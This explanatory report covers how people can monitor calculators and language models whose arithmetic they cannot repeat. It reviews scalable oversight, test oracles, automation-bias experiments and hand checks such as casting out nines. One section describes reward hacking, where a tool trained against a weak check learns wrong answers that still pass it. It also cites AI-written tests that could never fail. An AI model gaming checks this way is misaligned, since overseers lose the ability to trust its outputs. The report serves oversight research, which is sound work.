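# How people can monitor a calculating tool whose errors they cannot easily check

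## The problem of relying on a calculation you cannot repeat

People rely on machines for arithmetic that they could not do themselves, or could not do in the time they have. The machine may be a pocket calculator, a spreadsheet, a computer's processor or a language model, which is an AI system trained to produce text. A language model may calculate internally or by running code. In this report, "the tool" means any such machine, and "the user" means the person who relies on its answer and cannot readily reproduce it. Tools make mistakes, and the user has to identify wrong answers without already knowing the correct ones.

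Suppose a user asks for 4,837 × 7,629 and the tool correctly returns 36,901,473. A user who never learned long multiplication cannot check this directly, and would probably have accepted 36,801,473, which is wrong, just as readily. Both answers look plausible. Language models often make errors that are this hard to notice. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplication problems, which they had to answer without running code. One of them, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. In the example, an error of that size would be about 406,000, enough to turn 36.9 million into 37.3 million. Psychologists have tested whether people notice such errors by giving them calculators rigged to produce false results.

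### Why the user cannot verify the answer

The most obvious obstacle is lack of skill, as when the user does not know how to multiply large numbers on paper. A bookkeeper who knows long multiplication may still lack the time, because a customer is waiting and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes sixteen single-digit products and then a round of additions, perhaps two minutes if done carefully. There may also be too many answers to check. At that rate, recalculating a spreadsheet of 10,000 such products would take the bookkeeper 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks.

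The user's options depend on which of these obstacles they face. A bookkeeper with too many answers to check can still verify any one of them, so they can check a sample to see how accurate the tool was. Someone who lacks the skill can't verify even one answer by repeating the calculation, however much time they have, and needs a check that is easier than the calculation itself.

People who supervise AI face the same obstacles. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that human supervision scales badly when an AI agent acts faster than a person can review its work, or works outside the reviewer's expertise. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors at the task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016)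 had used the term for the related problem of keeping a system's behaviour safe when judging it properly takes too many resources to do often.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the first obstacle to checking will be the volume of output. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say AI already writes 75% or more of their new code. It also found that leading open-source AI projects are receiving more code, with fewer human review comments per line. The drop in comments is weak evidence on its own, since the rate would also fall if the new code were more routine. But the argument does not depend heavily on it, because output keeps growing while people read at roughly the speed they always did.

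### Checking without recomputing

People can often check an answer without repeating the calculation. Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* gives the example of a program that returns 7,000,000 for 1.465732 × 2.74312. Few people know the product offhand, but both numbers are below 3, so it must be below 9. Similarly, a user who does not know how to calculate a square root can still check one by multiplying it by itself.

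Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* sorts tasks by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to verify. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to verify as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anybody can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing the diet would take years. So whether a user can supervise a tool depends on the task as well as on the tool. Cook's *Automation and Validation* argues that an AI system that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable, provided the user has some way to identify the other 10%. For some problems, the tool can supply a certificate, which is extra output that makes its answer easy to confirm.

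A check here is any procedure that accepts or rejects an answer without simply trusting the tool. It can fail by accepting a wrong answer (a false acceptance, which Kaner calls a "miss") or by rejecting a right one (a false alarm). Either error is easy to avoid if the user does not mind the other, since accepting every answer prevents false alarms and rejecting every answer prevents false acceptances.

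What an acceptance is worth depends on the tool's error rate too. If a share *e* of the tool's answers is wrong, and the check passes a share *a* of the wrong answers and rejects a share *f* of the right ones, then the share of wrong answers among those it accepts is

*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)).

Cook's tool is wrong one time in ten. Suppose its answers go through a hypothetical check for which *a* and *f* are both one in ten. Out of 1,000 answers, the check accepts 810 right ones and 10 wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 10% among all answers to about 1.2% among accepted ones. It also rejects 90 wrong answers and 90 right ones, so half its alarms are false. If the tool erred only once in a thousand answers, more than 99% of the alarms would be false, and users might understandably ignore them.

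This is less of a problem in arithmetic, where many checks test a property that every correct answer must have, so a correct answer fails only if the user misapplies the check. The product of 4,837 and 7,629 must end in 3, because 7 × 9 = 63, but many wrong answers also end in 3. Cook describes consistency checks in general as necessary but not sufficient, and almost all the risk with such checks is of accepting a wrong answer.

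A check that misses an error is worse than one that raises a false alarm, because a false alarm at least makes somebody look again. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written entirely by AI, reports twelve defects in the project's own tests. Some of those tests could not fail, whatever the system did, and no other test exposed them. The AI agent doing the programming found two by reading the printed output, where an error message appeared directly above a report of success.

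### The oracle problem

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. To test a program, they give it an input and check whether the output is correct. They call whatever determines this a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. Many programs have no oracle, often because people wrote them to find answers that nobody knew.

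Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) made this problem central to the subject. According to Kaner, the accepted view until then was that a good test compared a program's output with a known result. Weyuker argued that such an oracle is seldom available in practice and may not exist at all, and that testers rely on partial oracles, which let them recognise an answer as impossible without knowing the right one. The 7,000,000 was rejected in this way. Kaner adds that practitioners took little notice until the late 1990s.

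Barr and colleagues later formalized the problem. They imagine a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, but concede that nobody can know it outside trivial cases. A real oracle is sound if it accepts no wrong answers and complete if it rejects no right ones, and in general it cannot be both. Where no automatic oracle is good enough, they write, the last resort is a person who judges the output, but that helps little here because the person cannot do long multiplication.

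A test oracle, which decides whether a program's output is correct, needs a source for its knowledge of the right answer. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) give the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. It correctly returns "false" for 1900, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, but an oracle needs to get that rule from somewhere to confirm the answer. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which language models write oracles or act as oracles, and asked what could be cited in each if someone challenged the verdict. In just over half, there was no written specification of what the program should do. A check that encodes only a model's guess can look identical to one that encodes a written rule.

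They say that their ordering of sources is a conceptual claim and that they measured no error rates. A sloppy specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested program. Still, their question is the right one to ask about any check on the running example. If the user asks the tool whether it is sure and it answers yes, the user has consulted the same source twice. The rule about the final 3 comes from the multiplication table, which would be the same even if the tool were broken.

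### Random, systematic and strategic errors

How well a check works also depends on why the tool goes wrong.

On 18 May 2003 an electronic vote-counting machine in Schaerbeek, a suburb of Brussels, reported 4,096 more votes than the ballot slips showed. The machine had passed thorough testing, according to the newspaper Dawn. Generalist Academy's *Cosmic election* (2019) notes that 4,096 is 2 to the power 12, the amount a computer adds to a total when one particular binary digit flips from 0 to 1. Technicians blamed a cosmic ray. That is likely but unproven, since, as Gizmodo reports, investigators usually reach such a diagnosis by ruling everything else out. If the same digit flipped from 1 to 0 in 36,901,473, the result would be 36,897,377, which looks plausible. Testing the machine beforehand does not guard against a random error like this, but running the calculation again very probably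 exposes it, because the same error is unlikely to recur.

Repeating a calculation does not expose a systematic error, because the same kind of input produces the same error each time. Excel 2007, for example, displayed the answer to 77.1 × 850 as 100,000 instead of 65,535. Plus' *Excel 2007 Bug* (2007) lists 10.2 × 6,425 and 20.4 × 3,212.5 as further triggers. According to Microsoft's *Fix for issue in Excel 2007 involving calculation of numbers around 65,535*, the bug affected twelve results, and the program stored the correct value but displayed the wrong one. A user could have tried thousands of other products without finding the error.

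The same tool can make both independent errors and errors that follow a pattern. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested language models from 2025 and earlier on adding pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long. Many errors were slips in carrying, where a column summed to 9 and the model carried a one anyway, or summed to 10 and it did not. These looked much like independent accidents. If each such column goes wrong with probability *p*, a sum containing *n* of them comes out right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a 1% risk per column leaves an 82% chance of getting all twenty right in a sum with twenty such columns. Other errors came from misaligning the two numbers, and these followed a pattern. GPT-5, which made mostly alignment errors, did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, probably because the software that prepares its input splits long numbers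 into groups of three digits. Access to code removed most of the errors for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model tested with it. The remaining errors arose when the model did not use the code or miscopied the result.

Strategic errors are errors made by a tool that gains by passing the user's check. Suppose a user accepts any product of 4,837 and 7,629 that has eight digits and ends in 3, and training rewards the tool for each acceptance. The wrong answer 38,214,903 then gets the same reward as the correct one, and if it takes less work to produce, training will favour it. Amodei and colleagues use the term reward hacking for the general phenomenon, in which an easy solution meets the designer's objective as stated but defeats its purpose. Their example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess and switches off its own vision. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because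 training reinforces whatever passes the check.

The usual way of rating a check assumes that errors occur independently of it. If correct answers must end in 3 and the last digits of wrong answers are spread evenly, checking the last digit catches nine wrong answers in ten. But once the tool has learned that answers must end in 3, its wrong answers all end in 3 too, and the check catches none of them.

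### What arithmetic makes easy

Arithmetic suits the study of this problem because a calculation such as 4,837 × 7,629 has one correct answer, and that number is all the user wants. Software can rarely be judged by its answer alone. Kaner repeats an example from the tester Doug Hoffman, in which a program correctly adds 2 and 2 but takes ten hours to do it. People have also understood the structure of arithmetic for centuries, so they can work out exactly which errors a given check will miss.

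Someone else can grade the results afterwards. Bowman and colleagues used this approach in their experiments, following a proposal by Ajeya Cotra known as sandwiching. People who lack the expertise for a task try to get reliable answers from an AI system more capable than they are, without help from experts, and someone who knows the answers marks the outcome only at the end. Their own trial was small, with 100 questions for each of two tasks and an answer key in place of the experts. People using an unreliable chat assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. For arithmetic, a second computer can do the marking. To measure false acceptances, the experimenter must know the right answers and the user must not.

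Few tasks are as easy to check as arithmetic, where a user can catch some errors by looking at the last digit. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* observes that mathematical reasoning often has intermediate steps with verifiable answers, while open-ended work by AI agents often does not. The question itself can also be wrong, which rarely happens with multiplication. Cook once looked into collision-avoidance software for drones and found a program with a formal proof of correctness, but the proof held only for two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude.

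## Whether people notice a wrong answer that looks right

The easiest check on a calculation is to look at the answer and ask whether it seems right. A user who knows no other check has to rely on this one. Measuring how well it works requires some deception, so in *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) tested 482 students at two American universities with an on-screen calculator programmed to give wrong answers.

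### An altered calculator

LaCour and colleagues told the students they were helping to try out a tutoring program. The calculator appeared on the screen during a set of six problems, and students could choose whether to use it. In the first study, half of the 240 students had a calculator that worked. For the other half, it added 15% to the answers to only the third and fifth problems, so that 1994 − 1942 came out as 60 instead of 52, and 6,766 ÷ 12 as 648 instead of 563.83. The correct answers to the first two problems let students get used to the calculator before it made an error.

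A student counted as suspicious on a problem if they saw the false answer and then either entered the correct one (overriding the calculator) or retyped the whole calculation (re-checking). At the end, students could write comments in a box on the screen, including whether they thought something was wrong.

Few students reacted to the wrong answers. Of the 94 who used the altered calculator for the subtraction, 20 reacted to its answer of 60. Of the 109 who used it for the division, 8 reacted to its answer of 648. Only 4 of the 120 students with an altered calculator reported suspicion at the end. False alarms were very rare. Among the 120 students with a working calculator, two retyped the subtraction and nobody retyped the division.

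The measure probably misses some doubts. It counts students as unsuspicious if they felt uneasy about the 60 but entered it anyway, and the comment box did not ask about the calculator. This makes little difference to anyone relying on the result, since these students still entered the wrong answer. Re-checking did not help much either, because the errors were systematic and a student who typed the subtraction in again got 60 again.

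An error of 15% may be too small to notice. LaCour and colleagues tried errors of 30%, 60%, 90% and 120% on 61 people, and only the largest made much difference. They used the 120% error in a second study, with 120 students, where the subtraction gave 114 and the division about 1,240. Of the users, 53 of 87 reacted to the subtraction, but only 16 of 110 reacted to the division, even though its answer was more than twice the correct one.

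The second study also included two answers that broke a basic rule of arithmetic. The calculator gave −63 for −9 × −7, although two negatives multiply to make a positive, and 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9, although half of 0.9 cannot be more than 0.9. LaCour and colleagues expected users to be more suspicious of these impossible answers than of answers that were merely too big, but found no sign that they were. A third study, with 122 students, repeated the second and added a prize. The table shows how many calculator users reacted to each wrong answer.

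| Calculation | Correct answer | Answer shown | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 60, then 114 | 20 of 94 | 53 of 87 | 53 of 96 |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648, then about 1,240 | 8 of 109 | 16 of 110 | 28 of 94 |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | not used | 42 of 72 | 29 of 75 |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | not used | 26 of 99 | 36 of 94 |

This section gives counts because some percentages printed for the third study do not match its counts. For example, the paper gives 38.30% for the division, but 28 of 94 is 29.8%.

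### What made people notice

LaCour and colleagues measured students' numeracy with 28 questions, and students who scored higher were more suspicious of wrong answers in all three studies. In the second study, each extra point multiplied the odds of reacting to the oversized answers by about 1.13, so ten extra points roughly tripled them. Numeracy had no detectable effect on whether students used the calculator.

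The wording of the problem mattered too, at least when the errors were large. Some students saw "1,994 minus 1,942", while others read about a grandmother born in 1942 and had to say how old she was in 1994. The wording made no clear difference in the first study, where the errors were 15%, but in the second, where they were 120%, the concrete wording multiplied the odds of a reaction by about eight. When LaCour and colleagues compared the studies, they found that the larger error had no significant effect by itself. The increase in reactions came mainly from students with the concrete problems. A student may accept 114 as the difference between two numbers but question it as somebody's age. Only two of the problems with false answers came in both wordings, so it is hard to say how general this is.

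Slowing the calculator down did not change how often students became suspicious. In the first study, some students waited four seconds for each answer, which LaCour and colleagues hoped would prompt them to make a rough estimate in the meantime. Earlier research had found that students almost never estimate before they calculate.

The prize had no visible effect on suspicion either. In the third study, 12 of the top 15% of performers would each win a $5 gift card. These students scored higher on the numeracy questions than the earlier groups (16.6 on average, against 14.4), so they may well have been trying harder, but they were no more suspicious than the students in the second study. This is weak evidence about what people do when money is at stake, because the prizes came to about 50 cents per student and students were not randomly assigned to the studies.

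Students who noticed one wrong answer from the calculator kept using it about as often as before. In the second study, they were not significantly more likely to notice later rule-breaking answers, but in the third study they were.

### From calculators to AI

Calculators have a reputation for always being right, so the students had little reason to watch this one. Chatbots have no such reputation and usually carry a warning that they make mistakes, so we might expect people to watch them more closely.

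Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this on puzzles quite close to arithmetic. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known question of the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Orland reports in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that, across three experiments with 1,372 people, participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. The acceptance rate is close to the 74 in 94 who let the 60 through. Using the AI also made people more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer. Faulty AI lowered accuracy even when, in one experiment, Shaw and Nave paid for correct answers and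 gave feedback.

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. It overlaps with confirmation bias, people's more general habit of favouring information that fits their beliefs. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) looked for both biases in people whose job was to check an AI system's answers.

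In the larger of the two experiments, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants stated how likely they thought each answer was, read the answer and reasoning given by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. They knew the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right 75% of the time.

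The research helped participants tell good answers from bad ones to some extent, because they moved further towards the model's answer when it was right. But they also moved towards it when it was wrong, and finished their research more confident in the wrong answer than when they began. This happened even in a second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, much as a wrong long multiplication can contain mostly correct partial products.

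Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them research its answer. They got 73% right, compared with 74% for the others. The lists may have been too poor to help, since experts thought only about 40% of the questions would help a non-expert. Ten other people used only web searches and never saw the model's answers. They also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but there is no sign that seeing the model's answer improved anyone's judgment.

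The smaller tasks in the other experiment gave a similar result. In it, 192 people answered four questions each, first alone and then after a conversation with GPT-3.5, an older model that was right on three of the four. They scored 55% alone and 71% with its help, still below the model's 75%. Half of them had first read arguments the model wrote for both answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but not overall.

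These results cast doubt on the more hopeful trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an unreliable assistant did better than the assistant alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the assistant. Much of the gain could have come from people answering the questions they knew and otherwise accepting what the model said. This strategy works when people know things the model does not, but it gives no protection on questions where they have nothing to contribute, such as 4,837 × 7,629 for somebody who cannot multiply large numbers.

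These experiments used models from 2023. Newer models are right more often, but that does not necessarily make checking easier, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

### Verdicts and evidence

If seeing the tool's answer biases the person checking it, one remedy is to hide the answer and show only the material behind it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind. Participants judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already run a web search on each sentence, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict with a confidence score.

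On all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and unaided people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. Jain and colleagues concentrated on those 280 sentences. They split the participants into ten groups of about 72, gave one group no help, and showed the other groups different parts of the fact-checker's output.

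Showing people the search results and quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that clearly improved overall accuracy on the 280 sentences. People given this evidence were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people given no help. When the fact-checker's verdict, which they did not see, was correct, the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

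Showing the verdict with the reasoning produced bigger gains and bigger losses. Accuracy rose to about 85% where the fact-checker was right, but fell significantly below that of unaided people where it was wrong, so there was no clear overall benefit. A verdict with a confidence score also made people less accurate where the fact-checker was wrong. Jain and colleagues call this overreliance. A verdict alone seemed to do some harm too, but the effect was not statistically significant.

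When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of participants, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, probably through practice. Evidence no longer helped these more experienced people on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone. Help that suits a beginner may therefore be wrong for the same person a few months later.

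In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked whether such results hold outside fact-checking. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception, and recruited more than 420 people. In the main comparison, GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, got 68.9% right, and the participants' majority vote got 49.9%. On the questions where the model was least confident, some participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

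This raised human accuracy on those questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues also describe this as overreliance, but their finding is milder than that of Jain and colleagues because the suggestions did not make people measurably worse. Participants also tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. The test covered only 122 questions, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

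A tool doing arithmetic has no web pages to quote as evidence. The closest equivalent would be to show, before the final number, intermediate results that the user can test. None of these experiments tested this, but they suggest that a confident total shown beside the working could undermine the working's value as a check.

### Whether the trust is reasonable

A commentary in The Conversation defended the students in the calculator study, arguing that they had no reason to suspect a calculator, that nothing bad would happen if they were fooled, and that nobody has time to decide whether to trust every tool they use.

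There is a lot to this. Suppose that an answer is wrong with probability *e*, that a check catches a share *d* of wrong answers, that a missed error costs *L*, and that the check itself costs *c*. If catching an error avoids the whole loss, checking pays when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a hypothetical check takes ten seconds and catches half of all errors, and each missed error wastes an hour. The check saves time only if more than one answer in 180 is wrong. A calculator's circuits fail far less often than that, so checking for circuit failures would waste time.

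But errors can come from the user as well as the circuits. LaCour and colleagues meant their false answers to stand in for mistyped numbers and wrongly chosen operations, which a working calculator will process as entered. The relevant *e* is therefore the error rate of the person and the calculator together, which could well exceed one in 180. The time a check takes also matters. Working out 6,766 ÷ 12 by hand takes a minute or so, while noticing that a grandmother of 114 is unusual takes no time. The defence is therefore stronger for students who accepted 648 than for those who accepted a grandmother of 114.

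AI can have a much higher error rate, yet deferring to it may still be sensible for an individual. In the experiment with GPT-3.5, anyone who copied all the model's answers would have scored 75%, four percentage points more than people scored by thinking about them. But someone who always copies also accepts every wrong answer, which is a false acceptance rate of 100%. An organisation that pays such a person to supervise the tool gets the same accuracy as it would without them.

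Trust in a reliable tool should also depend at least partly on its reliability. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can learn from experience how reliable an assistant is. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The assistant argued for the correct answer every time with some people and for the wrong answer every time with others, at least until the last question.

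When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%. Jones and colleagues conclude that, without feedback, a good record made an assistant no more persuasive than a bad one. People might learn more over months of use than in five conversations. But a user who never finds out which answers were wrong has no track record to judge the tool by, however long they use it.

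Even visible errors may change behaviour only modestly. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for a chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, while the success rates participants had just seen made the chance worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Between one failure and five, its value therefore fell by 20 cents but bids fell by only 6. Some participants may have bid low because they doubted their own ability to instruct the tool, but that would not so easily explain why bids fell so little. Failures on easy diagrams did not discourage people significantly more than failures on hard ones.

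Anthis and colleagues remark that people rely on calculators without hesitation because calculators behave as expected. Calculator users can also rely on the experience of millions of other people who have used the same operations and would have complained if they failed. This is a good reason to trust the machine, but not to trust a number they may have mistyped or a language model's answer to a question nobody has asked before.

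### What a person must know in order to check

If numerate people catch more errors, it matters whether people who rely on a tool still become numerate. Osano (2026) argues in *Ascertaining Learning* that they may not. A popular plan for mathematics education is to let AI do the routine work while people supply the judgement. According to Osano, this works only if people can verify what the AI produces, and some kinds of verification take almost as much competence as doing the work. People have traditionally built that competence by doing the routine work themselves, so students who hand it over too early may never become able to check it. A model trained on people's approval would worsen the problem if it learned what such students accept.

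Osano draws on an earlier argument about industry. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) pointed out that automating a routine task leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails, but without practice the operator gradually loses the skills needed for both.

Osano accepts that people also worried about calculators and that mathematical competence did not collapse, but thinks two conditions made calculators safe. Students learned the basics first, and a calculator could do only the mechanical part of the work, so they still had to formulate problems and construct proofs themselves. Language models produce plausible output for every part of the work, and they make confident mistakes that a novice cannot see.

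The calculator study suggests that watching a calculator for errors is not enough. LaCour and colleagues asked students to simplify −5.25², which by convention means squaring first and then applying the minus sign, giving −27.5625. Only 7 of 120 students in the second study and 9 of 122 in the third got it right. Most squared the number and then decided that the result should be positive. The calculator worked normally on this problem, so watching it for errors would not have helped.

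Direct evidence that AI weakens the ability to check is still thin. Osano cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand secondary-school students. Students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did better in practice sessions than students who never had the tutor, but worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints and withheld answers did not lower exam performance. The exam tested mathematics, not the ability to spot a machine's mistakes, and Osano warns against putting much weight on one short study. Osano also concedes that doing the work by hand may not be the only way to learn it, and calls the proposal to "construct before you delegate" a bet on an open question.

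How much competence a user needs depends on the kind of check. Osano calls a check bounded if it can confirm an answer without reconstructing the work, and unbounded if it cannot. Suppose a tool calculates the largest catch that a fishery can sustain. Its arithmetic may be correct, but if the fishery takes exactly that catch, a single bad year or a slight overestimate of how fast the fish breed can wipe out the stock. No arithmetic check reveals this risk, so the user has to understand the model well enough to ask what happens when its assumptions fail.

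Osano's example of a bounded check is much less demanding. Take a rule that turns any pair of numbers (*x*, *y*) into (2*x* + *y*, *x* + 2*y*). For some pairs, called eigenvectors, the rule only multiplies both numbers by the same factor. A tool reports that (1, −1) is an eigenvector with a factor of 3. Applying the rule gives (2 − 1, 1 − 2), which is (1, −1) again, so the factor is 1 and the tool is wrong. Osano writes that a student who could not find eigenvectors would be unable to run this check. This is hard to reconcile with Osano's own point that a bounded check lets people confirm results they could not have produced. The student needs only to double, add and know what an eigenvector is, which takes far less time to learn than the method for finding one.

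## Checking one answer by its size, last digit and remainders

The calculator in the study by LaCour and colleagues gave 648 as the answer to 6,766 ÷ 12. A student could have rejected this by noticing that 12 × 600 is already 7,200. The calculator also gave 60 for 1994 − 1942, but the answer has to end in 2 because 4 − 2 = 2. Checks like these take a few seconds and don't require knowing the right answer. People seldom make them unprompted, but anyone who can add and knows the multiplication table can learn them. Together they catch most wrong answers, including many that look right.

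### Bounds from rounded numbers

Rounding both numbers down gives a product that is too small, and rounding both up gives one that is too big. The answer to 4,837 × 7,629 must therefore lie between 4,800 × 7,600 = 36,480,000 and 4,900 × 7,700 = 37,730,000. To get these limits, a user can multiply 48 × 76 and 49 × 77, then add four zeros to each result. A user who finds that too hard can round to 4,000 × 7,000 and 5,000 × 8,000, which puts the answer between 28 million and 40 million.

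Two bounds are better than a single estimate because an answer outside them is certainly wrong. With a single estimate, the user has to guess whether a gap comes from rounding or from an error. For example, if the user estimates the product as 5,000 × 8,000 = 40 million and the tool returns 36.9 million, the gap of about 3 million could come from either.

Bounds are good at catching large errors. Excel 2007 displayed 100,000 for 77.1 × 850, but the answer must be less than 80 × 850, which is 68,000. Bounds also catch misplaced decimal points, which can be hard to see because every digit is correct. The answer to 48.37 × 76.29 is 3,690.1473. If a tool returned 369.01473, the user could reject it because the answer must be more than 40 × 70, which is 2,800.

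These bounds miss smaller errors, such as the wrong answer 36,801,473 or any answer that is 1.1% too high or too low, which was the average size of Qwen3.5-2B's errors. Rounding to three digits instead of two narrows the range to between 4,830 × 7,620 = 36,804,600 and 4,840 × 7,630 = 36,929,200, which just excludes 36,801,473. But calculating both products takes eighteen single-digit multiplications, nine for each, and the full calculation takes only sixteen, so a user who needs bounds that tight may as well do the full calculation.

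### The last digit

The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. For example, 4,837 × 7,629 is the same as (4,830 + 7) × (7,620 + 9). Multiplying this out gives four terms, and all except 7 × 9 = 63 are multiples of 10, so the answer must end in 3. Similarly, the last two digits depend only on 37 × 29 = 1,073, so the answer must end in 73.

Checking the last digit always catches a random error that flips a single binary digit in a stored whole number, as probably happened to the vote count in Schaerbeek. Such a flip changes the number by a power of two, and no power of two ends in 0, so the last digit has to change. The flip that turned 36,901,473 into 36,897,377 changed the last digit from 3 to 7.

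Bounds test the first digits of the answer and the last-digit check tests the final one, so an error in the middle can pass both checks. For example, 36,901,573 passes both, although its hundreds digit is wrong.

### Casting out nines

Casting out nines uses every digit. The user adds up the digits of each number and repeats this until one digit is left, counting a final 9 as 0. The user then does the original calculation with these single digits, reduces both the result and the tool's answer in the same way, and compares them.

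The digits of 4,837 add up to 22, and 2 + 2 = 4. The digits of 7,629 add up to 24, and 2 + 4 = 6. The product of 4 and 6 is 24, which reduces to 6, so the digits of the correct answer must also reduce to 6. The digits of 36,901,473 add up to 33, which reduces to 6. The digits of 36,901,573 add up to 34, which reduces to 7, so that answer is wrong.

The only multiplication here was 4 × 6, so someone who never learned long multiplication can use this check. The Indian mathematician Aryabhata II described the method around the year 950.

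Casting out nines also works for addition and subtraction. For division, MathWorld's *Casting Out Nines* uses the fact that the quotient times the divisor, plus the remainder, equals the number being divided. Dividing 6,766 by 12 gives 563 with a remainder of 10. The digits of 563 reduce to 5 and those of 12 to 3, and 5 × 3 + 10 = 25, which reduces to 7. The digits of 6,766 also add up to 25, so both sides reduce to 7. If a calculator shows 563.8333, the user first has to turn the decimals back into a remainder.

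### Why remainder checks work and what they miss

Casting out nines means comparing remainders after division by 9. Every power of ten is one more than a multiple of 9 (10 = 9 + 1, 100 = 99 + 1, 1,000 = 999 + 1). So 4,837, which is 4 × 1,000 + 8 × 100 + 3 × 10 + 7, equals 4 + 8 + 3 + 7 plus a multiple of 9. A number and the sum of its digits therefore always leave the same remainder.

It remains to show that remainders can stand in for the numbers in a multiplication. Suppose one number is *a* = 9*q* + *r* and the other is *b* = 9*s* + *t*, where *r* and *t* are the remainders. Then

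*ab* = 9(9*qs* + *qt* + *rs*) + *rt*,

so *ab* leaves the same remainder as *rt*. The same argument works with any other whole number, called the modulus, in place of 9. The last-digit check, for instance, is a remainder check with a modulus of 10. According to *Appendix to "Checksum calculators"*, people mostly use 9 and 11 because those remainders are the easiest to calculate.

If the tool's answer differs from the correct one by *E*, the two leave the same remainder after division by the modulus *m* exactly when *E* is a multiple of *m*. A correct answer always passes the check, because *E* is then 0, which is a multiple of every number. But when *m* is 9, a wrong answer also passes if it is off by 9, 18 or any other multiple of 9.

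Repeating a failed check before blaming the tool helps rule out a slip in the check itself. If a tool's errors have nothing to do with the number 9, one in nine of its wrong answers will be off by a multiple of 9, and casting out nines will miss those.

Casting out elevens misses one in eleven wrong answers. It works because powers of ten are alternately one less and one more than a multiple of 11 (10 = 11 − 1, 100 = 99 + 1, 1,000 = 1,001 − 1). Starting from the right, the user alternately adds and subtracts the digits, then adds or subtracts 11s to get a number from 0 to 10. To check 4,837 × 7,629 = 36,901,473, the user reduces 4,837 to 7 − 3 + 8 − 4 = 8 and 7,629 to 9 − 2 + 6 − 7 = 6. The product of 8 and 6 is 48, which is 4 more than a multiple of 11. The alternating sum for 36,901,473 is −7, and adding 11 also gives 4, so the answer passes.

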